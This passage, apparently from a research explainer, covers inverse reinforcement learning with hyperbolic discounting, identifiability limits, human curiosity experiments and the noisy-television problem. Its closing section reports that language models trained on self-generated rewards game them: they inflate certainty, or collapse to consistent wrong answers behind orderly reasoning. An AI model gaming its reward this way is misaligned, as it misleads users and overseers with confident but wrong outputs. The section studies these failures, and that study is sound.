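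$$P(\theta \mid \text{actions}) \propto P(\text{actions} \mid \theta)\,P(\theta)$$

The method starts by treating all parameter values within set limits as equally likely, then raises the probability of those that make the observed behaviour likely. Under this method, a walk like Alice's implies that she is either naive or choosing very erratically. If she is naive, she must like the cafe more than donuts, but not much more.

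The program can also account for mistaken beliefs. Perhaps Beth was heading to a noodle shop on her route and didn't know it was closed. A single walk often can't rule this out, so the program keeps both explanations and assigns each a probability.

In one case, the same person takes three walks, eating donuts on two and taking the detour to the cafe on the third. The program gives a probability of 0.59 that this person prefers the cafe. A version that does not model time inconsistency infers that the person prefers donuts and has to treat the detour as a random mistake.

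### Do people draw the same conclusions?

Evans and colleagues compared the program with human judges. In one experiment, 120 people saw Alice's or Beth's walk after two earlier walks that suggested a preference for the cafe. They gave the highest ratings to explanations in which the walker gave in to temptation or avoided it.

Without the earlier walks, temptation was a less popular explanation. Seventy-one people wrote their own accounts, and more of them mentioned mistaken beliefs or ordinary preferences, such as liking the second donut shop better, than mentioned temptation. The program also ranked these explanations above temptation, because temptation explains the walks only if the utilities fall within a narrow range.

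In the last experiment, 50 people judged the three walks, and 54 per cent thought the walker preferred the cafe, close to the program's 59 per cent. But the reported margin of error is 7 points, and the usual formula for 50 yes-or-no answers gives about 14, so either way the result is compatible with an even split. The experiment shows that people don't just assume the most frequent choice is the favourite, but it doesn't show that most of them infer a preference for the cafe despite the donuts.

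Agreement with human judges is also an indirect test, because the judges could share the program's mistakes. Evans and colleagues say that finding another standard is a priority for later work.

### One choice, several explanations

In the earlier puzzle-book example, a person could look up an answer for an immediate reward of 10 or solve the puzzle for a reward of 18 one step later. Suppose we see someone look it up. They may discount hyperbolically with a weight of $1/(1+t)$, which makes solving worth 18/2 = 9, or exponentially with a factor of 0.5, which makes it worth 18 × 0.5 = 9. They may also be perfectly patient and value solving at only 9. The table shows how likely each of these three possible people is to look up the answer now, and to choose solving if asked to commit three steps ahead, with $\alpha = 1$.

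| | Peek or solve now | Chance of peeking | Three steps ahead | Chance of choosing to solve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperbolic, solving worth 18 | 10 or 9 | 73% | 2.5 or 3.6 | 75% |
| Exponential, solving worth 18 | 10 or 9 | 73% | 1.25 or 1.13 | 47% |
| Patient, solving worth 9 | 10 or 9 | 73% | 10 or 9 | 27% |

An observer can learn more from a choice made in advance, because only the hyperbolic person then prefers to solve the puzzle. All three people make the immediate choice with the same probabilities, so it cannot distinguish them however often it is observed. If people never made random slips, one advance choice would show whether the hyperbolic explanation was right. With this much noise, an observer who starts with equal probabilities is about 50 per cent sure of the hyperbolic explanation after seeing one advance choice to solve, and 91 per cent sure after five.

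The advance choice doesn't clearly separate the other two people, because both prefer to peek however far ahead they choose. To tell them apart, the observer has to change the time between the rewards. If solving the puzzle took no longer than looking up the answer, the exponential person would solve it for 18, while the patient person would still peek.

The same ambiguity affects any attempt to learn how much people value discovery. Someone who reads the last page of a detective story first may care little about working out the solution, or may care a great deal but be impatient. An observer could ask her whether, for a holiday next month, she wants an ordinary edition or one that withholds the ending until she has read the rest. If she chooses the second, she probably values the discovery, but she may also value it and choose the ordinary edition because she naively expects to read the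 pages in order.

Curiosity adds a difficulty, because a reward for learning depends on what the reader already knows, whereas a donut in the lunch example has the same utility on every visit. The observer therefore has to estimate her knowledge as well as her tastes and impatience. If Ainslie is right about appetite, the number of detective stories she has read lately also matters.

### What no algorithm can recover

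Choosing better questions helps, but some ambiguity about the reward remains even with unlimited data. Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Agents with Non-Exponential Discounting*, prove this for any algorithm that learns only from behaviour.

They define a behavioural model as a function $f$ that takes a reward function $R$ and returns the policy that a person with that reward would follow. If $f(R_1) = f(R_2)$, nobody can tell the two reward functions apart by watching the person's behaviour. Besides naive and sophisticated policies, they define a resolute policy, which keeps to the preferences the person had at the start. They add the same sort of random noise that Evans and colleagues use to all three.

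Their example is a gym. Joining has a reward of −1, exercising has a reward of −16, and the benefits have a reward of 30 one step after the exercise. For someone who weights a reward $t$ steps away by $1/(1+t)$, joining and then exercising is worth $-1 - 16/2 + 30/3 = 1$ at the start, while going home is worth 0. Once inside, exercising is worth $-16 + 30/2 = -1$, so going home looks better. The resolute person joins and exercises, the naive person joins and then goes home, and the sophisticated person never joins.

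Call the naive member Carol, and compare her with an invented member, David, who enjoys joining but gets little from exercise.

| | Joining | Exercising | Benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carol | −1 | −16 | 30 |
| David | 1 | −2 | 2 |

Inside the gym, exercising is worth $-2 + 2/2 = -1$ to David, the same as to Carol. At the start, joining is worth 1 to each of them, to Carol because she expects to exercise and to David because he likes being a member, so they behave identically at every level of noise. But suppose an assistant plans for them with an exponential discount factor of 0.9. Exercising is then worth $-16 + 27 = 11$ for Carol and $-2 + 1.8 = -0.2$ for David, so the assistant should get Carol to exercise and let David go home.

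Skalse and Abate show that such pairs are very common. Let $d_1$ be the person's discount function and $d_2$ the one that the assistant plans with, and let $f$ and $g$ each be a noisy resolute, naive or sophisticated model. Their theorem covers environments in which every episode ends within a fixed number of steps and the person's actions affect the chance of reaching at least one situation before the end. If

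$$\frac{d_1(1)}{d_1(0)} \neq \frac{d_2(1)}{d_2(0)}$$

then for every reward function $R_1$ there is another, $R_2$, such that

$$f_{d_1}(R_1) = f_{d_1}(R_2) \quad\text{but}\quad g_{d_2}(R_1) \neq g_{d_2}(R_2)$$

Under exponential discounting with any factor other than $d_1(1)/d_1(0)$, we can also choose the two rewards so that they have different optimal policies, as Carol's and David's do.

The condition fails for the two impatient people with the puzzle book, because $1/(1+t)$ and $0.5^t$ both halve in the first step. For such cases, Skalse and Abate also prove that if two discount functions differ at any delay that could occur, then in at least one environment the same problem arises for every reward function.

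A new offer can distinguish a particular pair of reward functions. If the gym offered a free contract that forced members to exercise, David would prefer to join without it, while Carol, who already expects to exercise, would not mind signing. But the contract creates a new environment where the theorem also applies, so some other pair of reward functions will be impossible to tell apart.

The same ambiguity arises between two exponential discounters with different discount factors, so it doesn't depend on hyperbolic discounting. It comes from learning a reward from someone who discounts in one way, then planning with that reward while discounting in another. An assistant that planned exactly as Carol does would avoid the problem, but it would also join the gym and then go home. The theorem assumes that the observer already knows how the person discounts and whether they are naive, so the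 ambiguity is greater in practice. However, the theorem doesn't show how plausible the competing reward is. Most people would doubt that David joins a gym for the pleasure of joining, but they doubt it because they know people, and an algorithm would need that knowledge built in.

### Why some assumptions about people are unavoidable

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Mindermann and Armstrong consider an observer who knows exactly what a person would do in every situation but assumes nothing about how rational the person is. They describe the person by a reward function $R$ and a planner $p$, a rule that turns any reward function into a policy. The observer knows the person's policy $\pi$ and wants to find a pair $(p, R)$ such that $p(R) = \pi$.

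Every reward function passes this test, because one possible planner ignores the reward and always returns $\pi$. Someone who always looks up the answers might love doing so and choose well, hate it and always choose the worst action available, or want nothing and look up answers mechanically.

Mindermann and Armstrong show that preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of the planner and reward. Any pair that explains the behaviour must contain enough information to reproduce it, so no pair can be much shorter than a description of the behaviour. The three absurd explanations are close to this minimum length. The first, for example, uses a reward of 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for everything else, with a planner that takes the highest immediate reward. A realistic account of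 the person's tastes, impatience and other biases would probably be longer.

Flipping the sign of both parts also barely changes the length. A person who pursues $R$ competently behaves exactly like one who pursues $-R$ as badly as possible. An agent that picked the wrong explanation would work against everything the person wanted.

The argument depends on measuring length in a reasonable computer language, since someone could design a language in which the right answer is the shortest. It doesn't rule out learning values from behaviour, but Mindermann and Armstrong conclude that the agent also needs normative assumptions, which are assumptions about a person's reward or planning that observation alone can't supply. They note that people often agree about when someone is being irrational, which suggests that they share such assumptions.

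Evans and colleagues assume that people tend to choose what they value, that they discount hyperbolically if they discount at all, and that the same $k$ applies everywhere. The puzzle example also needs an assumption, because the advance choice identifies the hyperbolic person only if we rule out someone who enjoys planning to solve puzzles but dislikes solving them.

### Learning people's biases from data

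A designer could assume less about how a person plans and learn the rest from their behaviour. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) trained a neural network to imitate how a person plans, then used it to infer the person's rewards. They assumed that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks. They also tried two ways to get round Mindermann and Armstrong's result. In one, they first trained the network on 7,000 tasks with known rewards. In the other, they started with a network that planned nearly optimally, then adjusted it to fit the person's behaviour.

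The people were simulated agents moving through small mazes with seven squares that gave or took away reward. To score each method, the researchers planned optimally with the inferred reward and measured what share of the maximum true reward the plan earned. The table compares the version with known rewards against networks that assumed optimal or noisy behaviour. The last column shows results from an exact planner that assumes nearly optimal behaviour.

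| Simulated person | Network assuming optimal | Network assuming noisy | Network that learned the bias | Exact planner assuming near-optimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 87.3 | 73.9 | 86.9 | **98.1** |
| Naive | 86.4 | 74.4 | 91.1 | **96.1** |
| Sophisticated | 87.5 | 77.1 | 91.8 | **96.7** |
| Naive and noisy | 52.8 | 77.3 | **98.5** | 47.7 |
| Sophisticated and noisy | 51.5 | 74.5 | **98.8** | 48.0 |

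Shah and colleagues concluded that learning the bias helped, but that planning with a neural network hurt performance by more than learning the bias improved it. The first three rows fit this conclusion. Even a naive agent that stops at a small reward usually reveals where the rewards are, so the exact planner does well despite having the wrong model. In the rows with noise, the exact planner's assumption that the agent is near-optimal is badly wrong, and learning the bias roughly doubles the score. An exact planner that allowed for noise might have closed some of this gap.

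The starting assumptions were essential. When the researchers trained the network without known rewards and without starting it near optimal planning, one version earned only 2.6 per cent of the possible reward. Yet it correctly predicted 71 per cent of the naive agent's moves in new mazes, better than any other method they tried. This result illustrates Mindermann and Armstrong's problem, since the model predicted behaviour well but learned almost nothing about what the agent wants.

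Researchers can reasonably be asked to supply known rewards for a maze, but doing so is harder for curiosity, because they would need tasks in which everyone agreed how much a discovery was worth to the person making it. Shah and colleagues also warn that people probably have different biases in different tasks, so a model of someone's impatience learned from their shopping may poorly predict their impatience with novels.

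### When impatience makes people easier to read

Impatience can also make behaviour more informative about what a person values. Beth's detour implies that the cafe was worth between 16.7 and 20 to her, whereas a perfectly patient person who walked straight there would have shown only that they valued it more than a donut.

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, found that many biases can make a person's reward easier to infer. They simulated people with eight kinds of irrationality in small random environments and gave the observer the correct model of each person. For seven of the eight, the observer could infer the reward better at some strength of the bias than it could from a fully rational person. The exception was a bias in how people perceive gains and losses.

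One example is a driver joining a line of cars. A driver who plans far ahead merges the same way whether or not they care much about speed. A short-sighted driver who cares a lot about speed pulls out to overtake, so the observer learns something about what they want. When there were four possible rewards, the observer learned almost nothing from watching the far-sighted driver, while watching the most short-sighted one removed about half of its initial uncertainty.

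Hyperbolic discounting was among the seven, but not in the form used by Evans and colleagues. In the version that Chan and colleagues simulated, a single reward $r$ that arrives after $t$ steps is worth

$$\frac{r}{1 + krt}$$

so larger rewards lose value faster. Comparing $X$ after $n$ steps with $Y$ after $n+1$, the person prefers $X$ whenever $1/X < 1/Y + k$. The wait $n$ cancels, as it does in the exponential case. With $k = 0.05$, this person takes 10 over 18 one step later and makes the same choice three steps ahead. The experiment therefore shows that steep discounting can be informative, but doesn't test the preference reversals that distinguish Alice and Beth.

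The benefit depends on having roughly the right model. When the observer wrongly assumed that a biased person was only making random errors, it could do worse than if it had ignored the behaviour and kept its initial guess. But it often did much better when it assumed the right type of bias, even with the wrong strength. Recognizing that someone was short-sighted also helped, even when the observer was wrong about the form of short-sightedness. An assistant may therefore not need an exact $k$ for each person, although these results come only from simulations.

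*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) shows that, in the worst case, a small error in the model of the person leads to a large error in the inferred reward. For environments with continuous actions, Hong and colleagues constructed hypothetical people who differ arbitrarily little from the assumed model, but whose behaviour leads the observer to infer a very wrong reward. These people deviate from the model at exactly the actions the observer happens to see, which is unlikely in practice.

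They also found a condition that prevents this. Let $\theta^*$ describe the true reward and $\tilde\theta$ the inferred one. If the logarithm of each action's probability is a sufficiently curved concave function of the reward parameters, then

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \tilde\theta - \theta^* \rVert^2 \le \frac{2}{c}\,D$$

where $D$ measures how far the assumed model is from the person's real behaviour, averaged over the situations the person encounters, and $c$ measures the curvature. Roughly, the condition requires that an action which becomes less attractive as some reward grows doesn't become attractive again as it grows further. Improving the model then lowers the limit on the error.

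This assumes that unlimited data from a correctly modelled person would be enough to identify one reward. Skalse and Abate show that this is generally false if the set of possible rewards is unrestricted. Carol and David both fit the correct model perfectly, so the assistant could not use a better model of impatience to work out which of them it was watching. The designer would have to limit the possible rewards in advance, for instance by ruling out any pleasure in joining a gym.

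### When an exponential model is good enough

Hyperbolic models are also hard to compute with, because the standard equation for planning one step at a time no longer holds. Moore, Nofshin and colleagues (2025), in *When and Why Hyperbolic Discounting Matters for Reinforcement Learning Interventions*, looked for an exponential discount factor that could replace a person's hyperbolic discounting in the model. They consider an app that encourages someone to do physical therapy instead of, say, watching television. At each step, the app can send a reminder that temporarily makes the person more patient. It should send one only when the person would otherwise skip the therapy, because unnecessary reminders are annoying.

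They propose the factor

$$\gamma_{\text{safe}} = \frac{1}{1+k}$$

With $k = 1$, this is 0.5, the factor that matched the hyperbolic person's immediate choice in the puzzle example. It is exactly right for a choice between now and the next step, but overstates impatience for later choices. Three steps ahead, the hyperbolic weights are 1/4 and 1/5, so the matching factor would be 0.8. An app that uses 0.5 will therefore sometimes predict that people will give in when they wouldn't, but not the reverse. Moore and colleagues prove that the app never misses a necessary reminder, provided that actions have predictable results, effort along the way carries no penalty and the app models its reminders as fully effective. An older substitute, $e^{-k}$, is also safe but leads to more unnecessary reminders, since with $k = 1$ it is only 0.37.

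They then tested the factor on simulated hyperbolic people in 1,000 random environments, without most of these simplifying assumptions. When the app had to learn how each environment worked, the exponential model did better than several approximations of the true hyperbolic one. The hyperbolic model was better at predicting how much people valued their options, but its occasional mistakes made it miss more necessary reminders. When the app knew the environment from the start, the hyperbolic model did as well as an ideal app.

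The exponential model is good enough here partly because the app is given both what the person should achieve and $k$, which in practice would have to come from a questionnaire. The simulated people don't revise their plans as time passes, so the tests include no preference reversals. Moore and colleagues suggest looking for an exponential factor that would also work for inferring rewards. The puzzle example shows why that may be difficult. An observer who assumes a factor of 0.5 will infer that someone who chooses in advance to solve the puzzle values solving it at more than 20. When the same person looks up the answer on the day, the observer will infer a value below 20, and will have to treat one of the two choices as a mistake.

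## Does a reward for learning pick out what people care about?

An observer who infers rewards from behaviour must first decide which rewards people could have. For curiosity, the leading candidate is learning progress, and psychologists have tested it by letting people choose what to practise. Most of these experiments test whether people choose activities they are improving at. Few test whether the topic also affects their choice, as Looks claimed it does.

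### Choosing between monsters

In *Humans monitor learning progress in curiosity-driven exploration* (Ten, Kaushik and colleagues, 2021), 382 people played an online game with four families of cartoon monsters. On each turn, the player picked a family, saw one of its members, guessed which of two foods it liked and found out whether the guess was right. In the easiest family, a single visible feature determined the monster's preference. The second family had an extra feature that made no difference, and in the third the preference depended on two features together. The fourth family's preferences were random, so nobody could learn them.

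After 15 required guesses on each family, the players made 250 more on whichever families they chose. Everyone received a dollar regardless of how well they did. The researchers asked 196 players to learn as much as they could about all four families for a test, and gave the other 186 no goal. The table shows how the two groups divided their free guesses.

| | Easiest | Second | Hardest learnable | Random |
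|---|---|---|---|---|
| No goal | 33% | 21% | 22% | 23% |
| Told to learn | 21% | 19% | 23% | 37% |

The players who were trying to learn spent more than a third of their time on the one family that could not be learned. They could see that they were doing badly on it, but not that improvement was impossible. Players without a goal tended to choose the easiest family, although 52 of the 186 still mastered all three learnable ones.

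Ten and colleagues then modelled each player's choices. The appeal of family $i$ at turn $t$ was

$$U_{i,t} = w_{PC}\, PC_{i,t} + w_{LP}\, LP_{i,t}$$

where $PC$ is the player's success rate over their last 15 guesses on that family, and $LP$ is the change in that rate between the earlier and later guesses. Using both terms gave the best fit for 74 per cent of the players without a goal and 71 per cent of those with one, even after a penalty for the extra weight.

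Those percentages are shares of players, not of choices. The average fit implies that the model typically gave the choice a player made a probability of about 0.38, compared with 0.25 for picking at random. Just one of the two terms was enough for most of this improvement. The full model beat random choice by about 200 points on the Akaike information criterion, a standard measure of fit, but beat each player's next-best model by only about 22.

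The average weight on progress was also small, at 0.08 without a goal and 0.06 with one, compared with a standard deviation of about 0.64 across players. Many players must therefore have had negative weights and tended to leave families on which they were improving. The weight on success rate averaged 0.26 without a goal and −0.23 with one, so being told to learn changed the average preference from easy families to hard ones but left the weight on progress about the same.

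Following progress seems to have helped people learn. Among players guided mainly by progress, 64 per cent mastered all three learnable families, compared with 35 per cent of those who mainly sought out low success rates. The second group also spent more of their time on the random family. But the cause could run the other way. Someone who stays with a family until they have mastered it will be improving, and so will get a positive weight on progress whatever their reason for staying. Progress still mattered when Ten and colleagues added a term for familiarity, which partly addresses this worry. Addressing it fully would need an experiment that changed people's progress without changing anything else.

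Other tasks give similar results. In *Contributions of expected learning progress and perceptual novelty to curiosity-driven exploration* (Poli, Meyer and colleagues, 2022), people explored several environments with learnable but noisy sequences. They were more likely to stay where they were making progress, and when they moved, they preferred environments where they expected progress and ones that looked new. The same group found both preferences in 102 four-year-olds who played a touchscreen game about where characters were hiding (*Exploration in 4‐year‐old children is guided by learning progress and novelty*, 2024). The children who preferred progress more strongly also learned better.

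So progress affects what people choose from an early age, but it is only one influence and often not the largest. These games also deliberately keep the subject constant. Players' moves between monster families show how they respond to difficulty and improvement, but not whether they would care as much about learning a random seed as about learning a friend's tastes.

### Progress before the first success

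Someone trying every combination on a lock gets closer to opening it with each failure. Their success rate stays at zero until the lock opens, so a measure like Ten and colleagues' would show no progress before then. Molinaro, Colas and colleagues (2024) built a game around this case in *Latent Learning Progress Drives Autonomous Goal Selection in Human Reinforcement Learning*. On each of 144 free turns, the 175 students chose which of six potions to attempt and then guessed its recipe. Each recipe was a fixed sequence, with 12 possibilities for the short ones and 24 for the long ones.

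For a potion that the player had not yet made, the researchers measured how much searching remained:

$$L = 1 - \frac{\text{sequences tried}}{\text{sequences possible}}$$

$L$ is 0.25 after 18 failures on a long recipe and falls to zero once the player finds the recipe. A model that combined $L$ with success rate accounted for 63 per cent of the sample, and a version that also took into account which recipes shared parts accounted for another 22 per cent. A model that combined success rate with ordinary learning progress accounted for 12 per cent. Players tended to pick potions that they had not yet made but were close to working out.

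An agent rewarded for information would share this preference. If $n$ equally likely recipes remain, the next attempt yields an expected 0.25 bits when $n$ is 24, 0.41 bits when it is 12, and 1 bit when it is 2. The experiment therefore counts against measuring progress by success rate, but it supports the general idea of rewarding learning, and perhaps Schmidhuber's choice of bits as the unit.

*The Curious U* (2025), a review of theories of curiosity, points out that the learning-progress theory has no standard formula and that several different mechanisms could count as versions of it. A supporter can therefore usually find a version that fits a given set of choices. That is reasonable while researchers are still working out the right measure, but it means that a formula's success in one game is weak evidence that it will work in another.

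No version explains everything the students did. After learning all six recipes, some cycled through the potions as if rehearsing, although they didn't know a test was coming and had little left to find out. Eight students kept making the same few potions they had already mastered. Another 39 switched often and learned little. *Autistic traits foster effective curiosity-driven exploration* (2024) warns that averaging over a group can hide the mechanisms behind exploration because people differ so much, and these students are a good example.

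### Novelty, options and meaning

People also seem to value novelty apart from learning progress. *Recurrent Neural Network Exploration Strategies During Reinforcement Learning Depend on Network Capacity* describes an experiment by Samuel Gershman and Yael Niv in which people chose between a familiar option that paid off half the time and a new one that, judging by experience, would pay off only a fifth of the time. They chose the new option in more than 40 per cent of trials. People can learn more from an unfamiliar option, so a drive for progress could explain some of these choices, but in Poli and colleagues' first study, how an environment looked mattered separately from the progress people expected there.

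Effort is another difficulty. Schmidhuber's agent prefers whatever teaches it most for the least work, so a question should interest it less if it expects the answer to take more work. *More Time and Effort, Same Curiosity* (2026) reports that expected effort did not affect how curious people were. People may still decide that something they are curious about isn't worth the effort.

The largest study tests a different drive, empowerment. *Empowerment contributes to exploration behaviour in a creative video game* (Brändle, Stocks and colleagues, 2023) analysed 4.7 million moves by 29,493 players of Little Alchemy 2. Players start with water, fire, earth and air and combine them two at a time to make up to 720 things. Clay and life, for instance, make a human. The game gives no outside reward, yet 563 players made more than 1,000 moves.

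Empowerment is the drive to gain more options. In this game, Brändle and colleagues measured it by how many new things an element can help to make, which is 83 for the human and one for the alien. They compared each combination a player tried with a random one the player could have tried. Empowerment predicted the choice with a coefficient of 0.38, compared with 0.22 for a preference for elements the player had seldom used. Players were also more likely to continue after making something with many uses. Success itself made them slightly more likely to stop, perhaps because they liked to end on a success.

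A combination that fails opens no options, so empowerment partly overlaps with wanting to succeed. When Brändle and colleagues compared only pairs of combinations that would both succeed or both fail, empowerment's coefficient fell to 0.08 but stayed clearly above zero. A habit of reusing recent elements had a much larger coefficient, 1.76, partly because the game leaves failed ingredients on the screen. The results also don't show that people prefer options to learning progress. Making a human gives a player much more to learn as well as more options, and the researchers did not fit a model of learning progress.

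They then ran two smaller versions of the game with paid players. Both had the same structure, but one had scrambled pictures and nonsense names for the elements, such as "Froint".

| | Players | Average moves | Elements found | Weight on empowerment | Weight on rarely used elements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meaningful | 97 | 466 | 89 | 0.30 | 0.09 |
| Scrambled | 98 | 159 | 28 | −0.05 | 0.09 |

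Brändle and colleagues conclude that people need meaning to guess which elements will open up options. Looks could offer another explanation: people enjoy making life and humans because they care about them, and nobody cares about a Froint. Scrambling the names removes both the clues to which elements are useful and the things people care about, so the experiment can't separate the two explanations. An experiment that kept the names but changed the rules, so that mud led to 83 elements and the human to one, might separate them. If players learned the new rules and still favored the human, that would support Looks's weights. The scrambled game was also harder, which would have reduced players' progress and might by itself have made them quit.

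The newest comparison covers several drives at once. Lidayan, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Intrinsically motivated humans and agents in open-world exploration*, gave 26 children aged 8 to 12 and 24 adults up to twenty minutes with Crafter, the simplified Minecraft that Zhang and colleagues used. Nobody told the players what to aim for, and no score appeared. The researchers counted the milestones each player reached, such as making a pickaxe, and calculated three quantities from their moves. Entropy measures how varied the player's situations were. Information gain measures how new their actions were. Empowerment in situation $s$ is the most information that an action $A$ can carry about the next situation $S'$:

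$$E(s) = \max_{p(a)} I(S'; A \mid s)$$

If four actions reliably lead to four different results, $E$ is 2 bits. If they all lead to the same result, or to random ones, $E$ is zero.

Adults who scored higher on any of the three quantities also reached more milestones. For children this was true of entropy and empowerment but not of information gain, perhaps because they tried many actions that did nothing. The samples were small, and some of the correlation arises because reaching a milestone, such as making a pickaxe, lets a player enter new situations and do new things in them. Stating goals, which none of the three quantities covers, may also matter. Among the ten children who talked to themselves enough to analyse, those who more often stated a goal, such as needing meat, reached more milestones, with a correlation of 0.80. This may be because stating goals helps children explore, or because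 keen explorers have more goals to state.

*Computational Theories of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018) observes that experiments on curiosity also involve other motives that are hard to control, a problem that affects all this work. People in a study may want to please the researcher, finish quickly or avoid feeling stupid. The Little Alchemy 2 players chose to play, which is a major advantage of that study, but they already liked that sort of game.

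### The noisy television

Experiments on artificial agents avoid this problem because the designer knows exactly what the reward is. They can show what a given reward leads an agent to do, but not whether people have the same reward.

The best-known result comes from a television experiment in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Burda et al., 2018). The researchers trained agents whose intrinsic reward was their own prediction error, so the agents sought out whatever they failed to predict. Some of what these agents learned looks like play. A simulated robot did something like juggling, and two agents playing the video game Pong learned to keep up a rally. The researchers then put a television in a maze and gave the agent an action that changed the channel at random. This setup was a long-standing thought experiment, in which the agent never leaves the television.

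The real agents learned the maze drastically more slowly with the television there, but in long runs some of them eventually collected the maze's outside reward consistently. Burda and colleagues add that a distraction doesn't have to be truly random, because a predictable thing looks like noise to an agent whose model is too simple to predict it or that can see only part of what is going on.

Rewarding progress removes the television's attraction. Suppose the television has 16 equally likely channels, so each change gives the agent 4 bits of surprise however long it watches. A new corridor also gives it 4 bits at first, but this halves with every visit.

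| Reward in bits | Visit 1 | Visit 2 | Visit 3 | Visit 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Television, prediction error | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Corridor, prediction error | 4 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Television, progress since last visit | – | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Corridor, progress since last visit | – | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |

An agent rewarded for prediction error stays with the television, while one rewarded for progress explores the corridor and then looks for another. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) describes Schmidhuber's switch to rewarding progress as the first proposed solution to this problem. One later remedy counts how often the agent has visited each situation, which works in small worlds but not in ones where almost every situation is new. Another estimates how much of the unpredictability comes from chance, so that the agent can ignore that part.

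The agent has to estimate its progress from limited experience, and noise can look like improvement. The measure used by Ten and colleagues compares accuracy in the earlier and later parts of 15 guesses. For a family with random tastes, luck alone gives the difference a standard deviation of about 26 percentage points. Using 150 guesses reduces that to about 8, but the agent then takes ten times as long to notice real progress.

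In *Why learning progress needs absolute values* (2024), Chartouny, Girard and Khamassi argue that the usual formula for learning progress may be sub-optimal and propose ignoring the sign of the change. An agent would then also return to a task on which it was getting worse, which is sensible if the task has changed or the agent has forgotten something. But good and bad luck would no longer cancel out, so over 15 guesses the random family would seem to offer about 21 points of progress on average, for as long as the agent kept playing.

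Despite these difficulties, progress can guide an agent past many useless tasks. It did so in Zhang and colleagues' Crafter experiment, although there it was used to schedule the agent's tasks, not to reward it. Rewarding progress also does not answer Rayhawk's objection. A television that showed encrypted pictures and then the key would offer real progress every time, so the remedy for noise would not help. Empowerment has a similar problem, because a random television gives an agent no control, but a working remote with 16 channels gives it 4 bits of empowerment.

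Lidayan and colleagues also trained agents in their version of Crafter, with 13 runs for each reward and a million steps per run. One reward favoured varied situations, another favoured reaching unfamiliar ones, and a third directly rewarded milestones. The agents that sought unfamiliar situations did about as well as the children on everything except covering the map. The adults, who took about 2,700 actions on average, beat both kinds of curious agent on every score.

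The agents rewarded for variety had less varied experience than the other trained agents when the researchers counted only differences that a player would notice or could control. The reward was calculated from the agent's full, detailed input, where a slightly different arrangement of trees counts as a new situation. Lidayan and colleagues compare this to the noisy television, and it also resembles the silverware that worried Zhang and colleagues.

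The adults did not necessarily have a better curiosity drive than the agents. They already knew what a tree and an axe are for, while the agents started from nothing, and neither of the curious agents was rewarded for progress or empowerment. Matching the adults would not have shown that an agent shared their motives either, because an agent can explore a world well without caring about anything that people care about. The agents that earned rewards directly for milestones reached about as many per attempt as the adults did, with no reward for curiosity.

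### Language models that reward themselves

Since at least 2023, researchers have trained language models on signals that the models produce themselves, such as the answers they give most consistently. More recent work uses these signals as rewards in reinforcement learning. Normally, a model learning to solve mathematics problems is rewarded when its answer matches a known solution. Using an internal signal instead would let the model learn from problems that nobody has solved.

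*Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (2025) uses the model's confidence. The model writes several answers to a problem and learns to favour the ones about which it was most certain. At each step it assigns a probability $p_j$ to each of the $V$ words (strictly, word fragments) that could come next, and its certainty is the distance from spreading those probabilities evenly:

$$\mathrm{KL}(U \,\|\, p) = -\frac{1}{V}\sum_{j=1}^{V} \ln (V p_j)$$

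The reward is the average over the whole answer. The hope is that a model is usually surer of good reasoning than of bad, so practising what it is sure of will improve its reasoning.

With a vocabulary of only four words, we can see what happens when a model pursues this reward too far.

| Probabilities of the four words | Certainty |
|---|---|
| 25%, 25%, 25%, 25% | 0 |
| 70%, 10%, 10%, 10% | 0.43 |
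| 97%, 1%, 1%, 1% | 2.08 |
| 99.97%, 0.01%, 0.01%, 0.01% | 5.52 |

The last step hardly changes what the model writes, but it more than doubles the reward. The reward doesn't depend on whether the answer is right, and it has no maximum because the model can always push the probabilities of unlikely words closer to zero.

*Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) bases the reward on agreement between a model's answers instead. The model answers each problem many times, the most common answer counts as correct, and every attempt that gave it earns a reward. Earlier work had found that the most common answer is right more often than a single attempt, and that training on such answers can raise a model's accuracy.

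Suppose a model gives answer A 50 per cent of the time, B 30 per cent and C 20 per cent, and each round of training doubles the odds of the winning answer.

| | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 67% | 80% | 89% |
| B | 30% | 20% | 12% | 7% |
| C | 20% | 13% | 8% | 4% |

The model improves quickly if A is correct, but unlearns the correct answer if B is. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that, in general, this reward makes the probability of whichever answer was most likely at the start converge to 1, whether or not that answer is correct. Suppose the model faces 100 problems like this, with A correct on 60 and B correct on the other 40. Its accuracy starts at 42 per cent and rises towards 60 per cent, the accuracy of its majority votes. This gain is real, but it comes only from the model becoming more consistent about answers it already favoured.

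A model can do worse than stall at 60 per cent, because training on one problem affects its answers to others. If it learns to give the same answer to everything, every vote is unanimous and it earns the full reward. *Co-rewarding* (2025) describes a collapse of this sort, in which models trained on majority votes kept writing orderly reasoning but gave a consistent wrong answer in the final box. Their scores on tests of coding and general knowledge stayed about the same. Models rewarded for certainty failed differently, by concentrating nearly all the probability on a few tokens, as one would expect from the formula.

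These failures are common in long training. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) tested both rewards on several models and subjects, and all but one of the models eventually failed. When Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small general model, trained on science questions with majority voting, its reward rose sharply and then its performance fell. With certainty as the reward, its training collapsed. The exception was a version of the same model specialized in mathematics, which stayed stable on mathematics problems with majority voting. With certainty, it too collapsed after about 200 steps. This fits the example above, since the favourite answer of a model already good at the subject is more often correct.

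Models with 1.5 billion parameters are tiny by current standards, and larger ones might last longer before failing. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, published in October 2026, tries to explain why training on majority votes can track training on checked answers, and describes the conditions under which training without answers works as unsettled. It also lists reasons for caution about the successes: some gains appear even when the reward is spurious, some may come from test problems in the model's original training data, and reinforcement learning may mostly sharpen abilities the model already has.

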